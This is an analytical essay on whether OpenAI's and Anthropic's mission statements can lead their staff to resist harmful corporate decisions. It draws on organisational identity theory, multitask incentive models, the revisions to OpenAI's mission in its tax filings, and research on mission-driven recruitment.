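# Whether an AI company's mission can keep its staff and institutions acting for the public good

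## The claim that a mission protects a company from doing harm

A mission statement is a company's short public statement of its purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), each have one that names humanity as the beneficiary, and both have told their staff that the mission comes first. Some people argue from this that once staff see such a mission as part of the company's identity, they will notice and resist harmful plans, even those of their own leaders. If they are right, the public has a protection against AI companies that works from inside them and does not have to wait for regulators.

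### The two companies

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. They reasoned that a laboratory that didn't need to earn a return could concentrate on making AI good for people in general. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It has worded the mission differently in other documents. By March 2019 the company expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and it announced a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control (OpenAI, 2019). It released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in late 2022. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, now called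 OpenAI Group PBC.

Seven former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. They feared that OpenAI under Altman was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Time reported in 2024 that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of OpenAI's Charter. Anthropic makes the Claude family of AI models and is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the current wording of that benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Elsewhere Anthropic gives its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative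 AI". The company listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

OpenAI's mission concerns how one technology affects the world, and its Charter allows the company to fulfil that mission by helping someone else build AGI, whereas Anthropic's legal purpose describes a way of working, "responsible development", and the people it should serve.

### Missions, rules, duties and identity

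Suppose a model is ready to sell before the safety researchers have finished testing it. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that a company gains by having the best model on the market early, while longer testing gives it more confidence that a launch is safe. The company can settle the matter in advance with a rule, such as forbidding any launch until the model passes a named test. An employee then only has to check whether the model passed. A legal duty binds particular people, usually the directors, and somebody with standing can ask a court to enforce it. Safety culture is an organisation's shared habits of noticing, reporting and acting on hazards in daily work. For example, a tester writes up an odd result, and her manager reads it before the launch date. A mission can inspire rules, legal duties or a safety culture, but it is separate from them. It gives everyone in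 the discussion a purpose to argue from and leaves them to work out whether an early launch would serve it.

A mission statement can include a commitment that is nearly a rule. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but it leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

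An objective function is stricter than a mission. In mathematics, it is a rule that scores every available option so that a decision-maker can pick the highest-scoring one. A company's objective function is what its decisions in fact maximise, whatever its managers say. The mission "benefit humanity" doesn't assign scores, so two employees can both accept it and still disagree about whether an early launch is better than a delayed one.

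The argument also depends on the mission being part of the company's organisational identity, which the management scholars Stuart Albert and David Whetten defined in 1985 as what is central, distinctive and enduring about an organisation. In practice this means what its members believe to be so, and a published mission that nobody inside the company thinks about is not part of its identity. People partly define themselves by the groups they belong to, so an employee who thinks of her company as the one that builds AI safely has a personal reason to object when it does not.

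Albert and Whetten also allowed for organisations with more than one identity. In some, all the members hold both identities; in others, different departments hold different ones. Either could happen at a company that sells software and says it is protecting humanity. The second would weaken the claim that a mission prevents harm, since the people who care most about the mission might work in different departments from the people who decide on launches. Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000) disputed that identity endures. In *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability*, they argued that it is "relatively fluid and unstable" because members keep adjusting it to the way outsiders see them. They thought this useful because it helps organisations change, but it is also a reason to doubt that a mission will keep a company steady.

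### Six premises

The immune-system argument is the claim that a shared mission leads a company's own people and institutions to detect and resist harmful actions. It depends on six premises:

1. The mission states a pro-social aim clearly enough to guide choices. A pro-social outcome is one that benefits people outside the company, including where the company gains nothing from it.
2. The people who join the company, and those who stay, accept that aim.
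3. Their acceptance changes what they do where no rule compels them.
4. Staff can see harmful plans and can act together against them.
5. Leaders must yield to the staff or institutions that object, because of pressure or because of the law.
6. All of this holds when the aim is costly.

The argument needs all six premises to hold. Staff who believe in the mission cannot stop a plan they never hear of, and if they hear of it and protest, the chief executive may go ahead anyway. If each premise held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together only about 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). The true figure could well be higher, because the premises are not independent. People who sincerely accept an aim are also more likely to act on it and to organise. But when a great deal of money is at stake, several premises may fail together, as staff find reasons to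 read the mission loosely, keep quiet and trust the leadership.

When leaders share the mission, staff may have less need to organise against harmful plans, because a chief executive who thinks a plan is wrong can drop it herself. A mission probably does most of its good this way. This is still a weaker claim than the immune-system argument, which matters most when the leaders themselves want to go ahead with a harmful plan.

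### How the comparison works, and where it breaks

The comparison with an immune system describes the argument and is not a slogan that either company has adopted. In the body, immune cells recognise an invader by its markers, release chemical signals that attract other cells, attack it, and leave behind cells that respond faster the next time. In the argument, a company goes through the same stages. An employee reads a proposal and sees that it conflicts with the mission. She tells colleagues, a manager or the board. Together they object, refuse the work or vote the proposal down. Afterwards somebody writes a policy based on the episode or tells new recruits about it, so that people resist the next such proposal sooner.

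An AI company can miss a harmful plan from its own staff, much as the immune system often misses cancer because the dangerous cells are the body's own. The plan is likely to look familiar, because the people behind it work there and will defend it in the language of the mission. In its Charter, OpenAI worries about a competitive race that leaves no time for safety precautions, but also holds that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence. Employees can therefore quote the Charter accurately to argue for either slowing down or speeding up.

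A strong sense of mission can also cause harm. Staff who identify strongly with a company may come to see its survival as the mission, and then treat a critic, a regulator or a cautious director as a threat. In *Mission as Management*, a largely admiring essay on Anthropic, the consultant Meyer lists insularity first among the risks of the company's culture, arguing that deeply shared beliefs produce blind spots as well as commitment.

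In other cases staff are inclined to object, but managers can suppress their objections by restricting who knows about a project, dismissing people who object, or waiting for the objections to fade. Owning shares in the company can also discourage staff from objecting, because if they succeed they may lower the value of their own shares. OpenAI recognised this problem early and promised in its Charter to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

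The comparison of employees to white blood cells is also too generous, because employees report to the executives whose plans they may need to resist. Those executives set their pay and decide what information they see. An immune system has also encountered many pathogens, whereas an AI company may face only a few decisions that matter enormously, with little chance to learn from the earlier ones.

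### The case its supporters make

OpenAI made the case for a binding mission in 2019, when it employed around 100 people and was about to take investors' money. It wrote that "the mission comes first" and described itself as committed to it "legally and personally". Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter takes priority, even if they lose some or all of their financial stake. The paperwork opened with large purple boxes so that nobody would overlook this. OpenAI was trying to get people to accept the aim before they had much to lose by it. A signature shows that a person knew the terms, but not that she would still want to honour them once her stake had become a fortune.

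Anthropic's list of company values, in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, comes closer to the idea of staff as defenders. It describes the mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions" and says that "none of us are bystanders" where the mission is concerned. An employee could fairly take that as permission to object. But the list also asks staff to assume good intentions even when they disagree, and praises the mission for letting them "act swiftly together". Those qualities are pleasant in a workplace, though they could also make people slower to suspect that a colleague's plan is bad.

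In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei described how he tries to keep Anthropic's staff committed to its mission. He estimated that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on making sure the company's culture is good. With 2,500 employees, he could no longer involve himself in every training run, launch and product, so he worked on the culture, which would influence all of them. Every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for an hour about the models, the products, the industry and geopolitics, working from a three- or four-page document, and then takes questions. He also writes at length on the internal messaging system, often in answer to worries that staff have raised in surveys. He wants a reputation for telling employees the truth, without what he calls "corpo speak". He said that as a result everyone "has faith that everyone else there is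 working for the right reason", whereas people at other AI companies, which he did not name, fight each other.

This is a chief executive's description of his own company, so it is unlikely to be harsh. Taken at face value, it supports the premise that staff accept the aim. It also gives some support to the premise that they can see what is going on, since Amodei explains his plans to 2,500 readers every fortnight. It offers much less evidence about resistance. Amodei mostly describes cohesion, with people agreeing about the mission and debating how best to accomplish it. He answers questions, but nothing in the arrangement obliges him to change course if his answers fail to persuade. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) sets the remarks beside Anthropic's decision in the same month to drop a pledge to pause training if its safeguards were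 inadequate.

Amodei also said in that interview that Anthropic found a model trained on principles behaves more consistently than one trained on a list of dos and don'ts, because it copes better with cases the list doesn't cover. Something similar may well be true of employees, and that would be the best reason to prefer a mission to a thick rulebook. Even so, Anthropic kept a few absolute prohibitions for its models, such as the one on making biological weapons.

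Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has put more weight on outsiders. She told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits*, that the PBC form helps investors, employees and the public understand the company's intentions "and hold us accountable to them". In her foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, she wrote that she would not expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". This position is more modest and sounder than the immune-system argument because it treats the mission as a standard that others can check the company against. Two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, went further. In an article that Time quoted, they wrote that without external oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable" under the pressure of enormous profits, even with the best of intentions.

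### What "reliably" requires

A mission that occasionally restrains a company is worth having, but the restraint is reliable only if it lasts when it costs the company money, when the company grows and when its leaders change. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to prospective shareholders, that competitive pressure, the departure of senior executives or very rapid growth could pull it away from its mission and undermine its culture, as the Greek business site newmoney reported in *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is not an admission that the mission is failing, but it is a good list of the risks.

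The first thing to check is whether the mission has led the company to give anything up, because if following it has always been profitable, it has restrained nobody. Anthropic's founders present their devotion to the mission as a competitive advantage that attracts talented staff, and they may be right. A decision that both served the mission and helped recruitment is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if the two conflicted. The informative cases are those in which the company knowingly gave up revenue, a launch date or a lead over a rival. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that, in its prospectus, the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

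A culture that forms in a small company may not survive growth. In 2019, OpenAI had 100 employees, few enough that they could all know one another. Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture at a company of 2,500, but Meyer doubts that a chief executive could hold a company of 25,000 together that way. A source told Axios that Amodei himself has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons (*Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, 2026).

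A change of leaders is the hardest of the three to judge in advance. If the culture depends on one man's fortnightly talks, it may mostly fade after he leaves, even if his successor keeps holding the meeting. Most of OpenAI's original founders have left, but all seven of Anthropic's are still in its leadership, so nobody has yet seen how Anthropic's culture fares without them.

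## Whether a mission statement can work as an objective function

The immune-system argument assumes that the mission states a pro-social aim clearly enough to guide choices. An objective function would do this completely, because anyone who knew it could work out which option the company should take and would notice if it took another. The function has to rank the options, set weights for trading one good against another, and refer to something people can measure, and the decision-makers have to gain when that measure goes up. A mission that falls short of this standard could still be useful, but staff would have to rely on their own judgement wherever it fell short.

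### What "benefits all of humanity" leaves open

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". This gives a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others open. If two launch plans would earn the same and one is less dangerous to the public, anyone who accepts the mission will prefer the safer plan. Helping a customer build a biological weapon is clearly incompatible with the mission. But the wording doesn't settle whether to launch early or to launch a better-tested product later. The comparisons it leaves open are mostly the ones people argue about, in which the company would have to give up something valuable.

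OpenAI's directors would need weights to settle trade-offs under the mission. An early launch might bring forward a medical discovery and also slightly raise the chance of a disaster, and the mission gives no way to weigh one against the other. The word "all" in the mission makes this harder. If one person's loss is enough to rule out an option, OpenAI could hardly release anything, since most important technologies put somebody out of work. If large gains to many people can outweigh losses to a few, somebody has to decide how large, and whether future people count as much as people alive now. The law doesn't set the weights either. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the accountability of non-profits at Tufts University, pointed out in Claims Journal that the board of a public benefit corporation decides for itself how to weigh the interests it must consider.

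Progress on a mission is also harder to measure than revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The newspaper also counted 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company wrote that it could not assure investors it would achieve that purpose. No accountant could put a comparable figure on the benefit to humanity, and much of the benefit or harm would appear years after the decision that caused it.

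A company can measure substitutes for its mission, such as how many people use its products, but it may then pursue the substitute in ways that undermine the mission. The Week's *Anthropic* summarised remarks by the columnist Parmy Olson, who recalled that Mark Zuckerberg kept invoking Facebook's mission of "connecting people" after its 2012 share sale, while the company introduced harmful tricks to keep users scrolling. Facebook could count users and the hours they spent, and a manager could present an increase in either as progress on the mission.

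Finally, the people who make the decisions would have to benefit from making good ones. OpenAI declares in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning that it must put humanity's interests first. But OpenAI's employees own shares in the company. The Week reported that nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees became millionaires with its share sale. Employees' shares rise with their company's value whether or not humanity gains. Many of them surely also care about humanity's interests, so the question is how the two motives combine.

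### Jensen's objection and the stakeholder theorists' reply

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the economist Michael Jensen argued that a company with several aims has, in practice, no aim. He was criticizing stakeholder theory, the view that managers should serve everyone the company affects. A manager told to increase both profit and market share has no problem while the two rise together. But when a price cut would raise market share and lower profit, he needs to know how much profit the extra market share is worth. If nobody has told him, he can defend either decision by naming the aim it served. With a dozen aims, he can defend almost any decision, so his superiors cannot hold him to account.

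Jensen proposed that managers should look after customers, staff and communities, but when these groups' interests conflict, they should choose whatever most increases the firm's long-run value. He called this "enlightened value maximization".

Jensen's objection applies to OpenAI's mission even though the mission names a single beneficiary, humanity. Humanity includes the company's customers, staff, investors and competitors, as well as billions of people who have no dealings with it, and their interests conflict just as they did when Jensen listed stakeholders separately. But his remedy, maximising the firm's long-run value, is a poor one for a company whose product might cause a catastrophe. Jensen accepted that maximising value serves society only where companies bear the costs they impose on others, and he left it to governments to make sure that they do. Shareholders can lose no more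 than the value of their shares, so a harm ten times larger than the company's worth would count no more in a calculation of long-run value than one that just bankrupted it.

In *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”* (2004), the stakeholder theorists Freeman, Wicks and Parmar denied that a single objective makes a company easier to govern. They were answering Anant Sundaram and Andrew Inkpen, who defended shareholder value and had argued, much as Jensen did, that having more than one objective makes governing difficult or impossible. Freeman and his colleagues replied that managers have limited powers of calculation and cannot tell how hiring a human resources director in Omaha will affect Friday's share price. A manager who thinks he has a single number to follow may trust it too much. They also cited John Stuart Mill's observation that people sometimes achieve a thing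 best by not aiming at it directly.

Their moral argument is more relevant to AI companies. A manager who believes that his only duty is to make money for shareholders will find it easier to excuse harm to workers or suppliers. Freeman and colleagues called this "moral myopia" and gave the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth as examples, though they recognised that defenders of shareholder value deplored those scandals too. Sundaram and Inkpen answered in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”: A Reply* (2004) that their critics had confused economic value with moral values and had failed to offer "an empirically supportable alternative theory". They had a point, because three scandals at companies devoted to their share price don't establish that companies with broader aims behave better.

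Freeman and his colleagues also thought that critics exaggerated the conflicts between stakeholders. Customers, suppliers and employees who get a bad deal will leave, so a manager has to find arrangements that suit them all. That reasonably describes people who trade with a company. It doesn't cover people who have never bought anything from OpenAI and can't opt out of the effects of its products, although its mission is to benefit them too.

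The stakeholder theorists were defending a broad purpose as an aid to judgement, and the mission serves that role fairly well. It gives managers reason to consider questions they could ignore if they had only a profit target. But the immune-system argument depends on employees recognising when their leaders have betrayed the mission. If the mission leaves a decision to judgement, a leader who disagrees with her staff hasn't obviously betrayed it.

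### How product rewards can crowd out safety work

Even an employee with no doubts about what the mission requires has to divide her time. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using the example of a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly. A teacher's attention is limited, so when one kind of teaching earns a bonus, she gives up some of that bonus by spending time on the other kind.

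A simpler model than theirs is enough to apply the idea to an AI company. An employee chooses how much effort to put into product work, *a*, and into safety work, *s*. She chooses the amounts that maximise

*b·a + m·s − ½a² − ½s² − k·a·s*

Here *b* is her reward for each unit of product work, which could be money, promotion or praise, and *m* is the satisfaction the mission gives her for each unit of safety work. The two squared terms mean that each extra hour of a task is more tiring than the one before. The last term is the extra strain of doing both tasks at once, and *k* sets how strongly they compete for her time.

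She will increase each kind of effort until a little more of it would cost her as much as it brings in. That gives two conditions:

*b − a − k·s = 0*

*m − s − k·a = 0*

From the first, *a = b − k·s*. Putting this into the second gives *s = m − k·b + k²·s*, and collecting the terms in *s* gives

*s = (m − k·b) / (1 − k²)*

The same steps give *a = (b − k·m) / (1 − k²)*. Both formulas hold when *k* is between 0 and 1 and neither effort is negative. The results below are for *m* fixed at 1 and *k* at 0.5.

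| Reward for product work (*b*) | Product effort (*a*) | Safety effort (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.8 | 1.73 | 0.13 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 |

The employee believes in the mission as much in the last row as in the first, and would sincerely say so if asked, but she has stopped doing safety work. Her total effort has risen by half, from 1.33 to 2, so she might even look more dedicated. To keep her safety effort at 0.67 when *b* rises to 1.8, the company would have to raise *m* from 1 to 1.4, and it would have to strengthen her commitment again each time the product rewards grew.

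In this model, all the safety work in the table is still due to the mission, though the amount varies. If *m* were zero, she would do no safety work at any level of reward.

The result also depends on *k*. If the two kinds of work don't compete, *k* is zero and safety effort equals *m*, whatever the product rewards. If they help each other, *k* is negative and larger product rewards increase safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found the same in their model, where rewarding basic skills does more good if teaching them makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking. When people disagree about whether safety is good for an AI company's business, they are disagreeing about the sign of *k*. That sign probably differs from task to task. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data, so an engineer who fixes a leak is doing both jobs. But a researcher who wants to delay a launch for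 another month to look for signs that the model deceives its testers is competing with the product team.

The model describes one person making one choice about effort, and doesn't cover whether she would refuse an order or report a colleague. It also treats *m* as fixed, although admired colleagues might strengthen her commitment and growing wealth might weaken it. Nobody has measured *k* at an AI company, and real people seldom stop a task entirely at some exact level of pay. Shares are also a weaker incentive for most staff than they seem, since one engineer among 5,300 barely moves the share price by working harder on a product. Her *b* probably consists more of promotion and the excitement of a launch. A chief executive's decisions do move the share price, so the model may fit the people at the top better. The numbers illustrate how sincere belief can coexist with declining safety work,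 but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Holmstrom and Milgrom considered several remedies, none of which requires anyone to believe more strongly in the mission. In one case, a homeowner hires a builder whose care and helpful advice are essential but impossible to measure, while his punctuality is easy to check. The best contract pays him a fixed sum, with no bonus for finishing on time. The equivalent at an AI company would be to stop rewarding people for shipping products quickly. The employer can also restrict the competing activity, or put easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. A separate safety team applies this last remedy and protects its members from a high *b*, but they will need some power over launches for their work to affect what the company does.

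An employer may not be free to lower *b*, because competition sets part of it. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) adapts the multitask model to people who care about a social goal but also compete on a proxy, an imperfect measure of that goal. It represents a person's effort as an arrow whose direction determines how much she contributes to each. If the arrow has length 1 and points midway between the two, she contributes about 0.71 to each. If it points 20 degrees from the proxy, she contributes 0.94 to the proxy and 0.34 to the goal, although she is working just as hard. Pressure from rivals can likewise shift a company's effort toward the proxy while its staff remain as busy and idealistic as before.

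### How one mission supports opposite decisions

In a letter to prospective shareholders, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic's founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Someone who accepts both parts of that aim can conclude either that a careful company must stay at the frontier, building models as capable as anyone's, or that it must stop.

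The case for staying is roughly that powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, and that whoever builds it first will greatly influence how safe it is. On this view, Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would take its place, so the world is safer with Anthropic in front. In a June 2026 blog post, the company accepted that slowing the development of AI systems that improve themselves would be good, but warned against a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up". Dario Amodei has spoken of becoming "the preeminent company" in order to "pull the ecosystem along with us".

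Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, called Anthropic's argument for racing ahead "unfalsifiable circular logic". By this reasoning, Anthropic must hurry whether it is catching up with a rival or protecting a lead, and greater danger makes it more important that a careful company wins. She concluded that "nothing could make it stop".

Evidence could count against parts of the reasoning. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told Olson that he doubts there will be a sudden "intelligence explosion" in which the first company to reach self-improving AI leaves everyone else behind. If he is right, being first matters less. The reasoning would also be weaker if Anthropic were no more careful than its competitors. As some evidence of this, Olson wrote that it doesn't seem to have many more safety staff than they do, and that it had recently refused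 a British AI security agency access to its latest model. Anthropic's presence might also make its rivals work faster.

Invented numbers show how much depends on that last point. Suppose that staying at the frontier gives Anthropic a 40% chance of building the decisive system in place of a careless rival, and that doing so would lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. Staying then reduces the risk by two points on average. If Anthropic's presence also makes everyone hurry, it should stay if the hurry adds one point of risk but stop if it adds three. Two employees could agree about the value of every human life and still disagree about whether Anthropic should stay, because nobody knows how to measure the risk added by the hurry, and being more afraid of AI in general wouldn't settle the question for either of them.

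The charge that nothing could make Anthropic stop has a partial answer. Mowshowitz found in the company's prospectus that it would unilaterally accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. An agreement that bound its rivals would therefore change its conclusion, so its reasoning isn't strictly unfalsifiable. But that condition depends only on what rivals do, and not on how dangerous Anthropic's own models turn out to be. Anthropic's pledge to pause training, which it dropped in February 2026, did include a condition about the danger of its own models. Olson's criticism would lose most of its force if the company named in advance a test result that would make it stop alone.

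Anthropic has a commercial reason to stay at the frontier as well as the argument from its mission. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also claims in its prospectus that the business will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve self-improving AI. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic wanted investors' money for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admitted that its safety work might not keep up. Anthropic would probably stay at the frontier whether it was pursuing its mission or profit, so its staying is little evidence of which one guides it. The argument for staying could still be right, and the people who make it could be sincere.

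Every company that thinks well of itself can use the same reasoning. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic observed that influential figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all describe AI progress as unstoppable. If each company races because it expects the others to, that prediction becomes more likely to come true. Belief in the mission can strengthen this tendency. A former Anthropic employee told The Washington Post that many of the staff think it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power, because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. The immune-system argument depends on these employees objecting when their company becomes dangerous, but the mission has given them a reason to welcome its growth.

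### Who may rewrite the objective

An objective function also has to stay the same while people are following it. OpenAI's non-profit must describe its mission each year in its tax return to the US Internal Revenue Service, which can use the description to judge whether the organisation should keep its tax exemption. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the descriptions in the returns for 2016 to 2024 and listed the changes in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

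In its 2016 tax return, OpenAI gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and called itself "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". This was closer to an objective function than anything OpenAI has written since. "Most likely" is a rule for ranking options by their probability of benefit and choosing the highest. "Unconstrained" is close to a weight, since it lets the company disregard profit when it chooses. OpenAI also said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly, a promise outsiders could check.

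OpenAI dropped the promise of openness from the 2018 return. In 2021 it replaced "most likely to benefit" with "benefits". Willison took this as a sign of growing confidence, but the change also removed the ranking of plans, since any plan that did some good would satisfy the new wording. In the same return, OpenAI changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself. In 2022 it added "safely", making the mission to build AI "that safely benefits humanity". It kept that text in 2023, then replaced all of it for 2024 with the sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which omits both "safely" and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

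Ebrahim noticed the change when the 2024 return became public in November 2025, shortly after OpenAI restructured its business to attract more investment. He wrote in Claims Journal that the deletions show OpenAI giving profit "a higher priority than the safety of its products". He acknowledged that OpenAI still mentions safety when discussing the mission on its website, and that the restructuring came with safety conditions, including a committee with authority over risky releases. But he thought it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because the mission itself no longer mentions it.

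OpenAI explained that it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI" and sharing the benefits (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal," the company wrote.

The record supports OpenAI on one point, that the 2024 sentence wasn't new. It had been in the Charter since 2018, followed by a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". For six years OpenAI described its mission one way to the public and another way to the tax authority, and in 2024 it adopted the public version for both. Gioino wrote that the word "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but her own list of the texts has it only in those for 2022 and 2023. Still, every filing from 2016 to 2023 contained the phrase "safe AI technology", and the one for 2024 doesn't mention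 safety at all.

The deleted phrase about financial return is probably better evidence for Ebrahim's view than the missing adverb. It was the only part of the text that dealt with a conflict between the mission and money. OpenAI kept it in its tax returns for five years after setting up a for-profit arm in 2019, while investors put in billions in exchange for a share of future profits. So the phrase had already failed to prevent the change in the business when OpenAI removed it. In 2025, an employee objecting to a decision as too commercial could no longer quote the phrase, as she could have in 2023.

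Anthropic has changed its wording too, though less. According to a second post by Willison (2026), its 2021 founding document committed it to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and it had adopted a different text by 2024. The current version keeps the word "responsible" but refers to humanity's long-term benefit, so a manager can now defend a present harm by pointing to a distant benefit that nobody will be able to check for years.

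## Whom a mission recruits and keeps, and what growth changes

A vague mission can still guide a company if its staff care about the aim behind the words. The immune-system argument works only if such people join the company, stay, and remain numerous enough to matter as it grows.

### Why believers accept weaker bonuses

Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), explained how a shared mission can take the place of some pay. In their model, an employer wants a project to succeed but cannot observe how hard the worker tries. Her effort, *e*, is the probability of success, and it costs her ½e². If the project succeeds, the employer gains *π*, and the worker gets a bonus *b* plus, if she shares the mission, some satisfaction *θ*. She chooses the effort that maximises

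*e·(b + θ) − ½e²*

which gives *e = b + θ*. A unit of satisfaction therefore motivates her exactly as much as a unit of bonus. The employer has to pay for the bonus but gets the satisfaction free. The employer maximises *(π − b)·(b + θ)*, and the best bonus is

*b = (π − θ) / 2*

or zero if the worker values success more than the employer does.

Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. If she values success at 0.2, the employer can cut the bonus to 0.2, and she succeeds 40% of the time. The employer's expected gain after paying her rises from 0.09 to 0.16. (The full model also includes a small fixed wage, which these figures leave out.)

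Competition for staff reduces this saving. If a rival makes the believer an offer worth 0.18 to her, her employer must double her bonus to 0.4 to keep her, although she believes in the mission as much as before. A worker with no interest in the mission would demand 0.6, the employer's whole gain. Besley and Ghatak cited hospital studies that fit this pattern. For-profit hospitals relied more on performance bonuses for managers than non-profits did, but as competition increased, the non-profits tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic results.

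Anthropic pays staff software engineers base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, and also gives them shares. This high pay is poor evidence that its employees have stopped caring about the mission, because in such an expensive market Anthropic would have to pay a lot even to recruit people who believe in it.

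In this model, the same success earns an employee a bonus and advances the mission. At an AI company, bonuses and the mission may depend on different work, as in the choice between product work and safety work, and an employer could then use an employee's enthusiasm for the mission to get more product work from her. The model also assumes that employers know exactly who shares the mission, which no interviewer can know.

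### Who answers an advertisement with a purpose

In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), the economists Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List tested whether telling job-seekers about a firm's socially useful work helps it recruit. They set up a firm and hired people to do data entry, randomly varying the pay they offered and whether job-seekers read about the firm's social work. The social message brought in 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% increase in pay would have. It also attracted people who worked faster and more accurately. Pay and purpose reinforced each other, so an employer did best by offering both, as Anthropic does.

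Burbano (2016), in *Social responsibility messages and worker wage requirements*, found that workers in online labour marketplaces would accept less money for the same job after reading about the employer's social responsibility. The best performers gave up the most pay. Her survey suggested that workers took the message as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly, and she explained in *Can companies pay less by doing good* that the effect apparently did not come from altruists.

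This is a problem for the immune-system argument, which depends on recruits who care about people outside the company. Someone who joins because the employer seems decent may be loyal and talented and still have no particular wish to protect strangers from its products. Attracting better applicants may not improve conduct either. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2020) employed more than 1,500 people and found that the social message led 24% more of them to shirk. They attributed this to moral licensing, in which doing good in one way makes people feel entitled to behave worse in another.

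All of these jobs were small, and nobody had to give up a fortune for the employer's mission. The experiments support the claim that a mission changes who applies, but they don't measure how many AI researchers would give up their shares for one.

### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic asks its applicants about this directly. Axios reported that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee the company has nominated for the task. One applicant said the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary and how they handled it.

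Daniela Amodei has said that the company has held culture interviews "since day one". Two former employees told Axios that the stock question was added later, and posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, date it to 2025, when the shares were worth enough to make the question meaningful.

Shortly before the share sale, Dario Amodei told investors that Anthropic rejects technically gifted people who don't fit, including those who "aren't oriented towards the public benefit", according to Gomez in *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*. He said he spends "probably 40, 50 percent" of his time on talent and culture, a little more than he had estimated in February. Outsiders can't judge how strict this filter is without a count of the people Anthropic has turned away. Amodei himself may not be fully satisfied with it, given his reported doubts about newer employees'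 motives.

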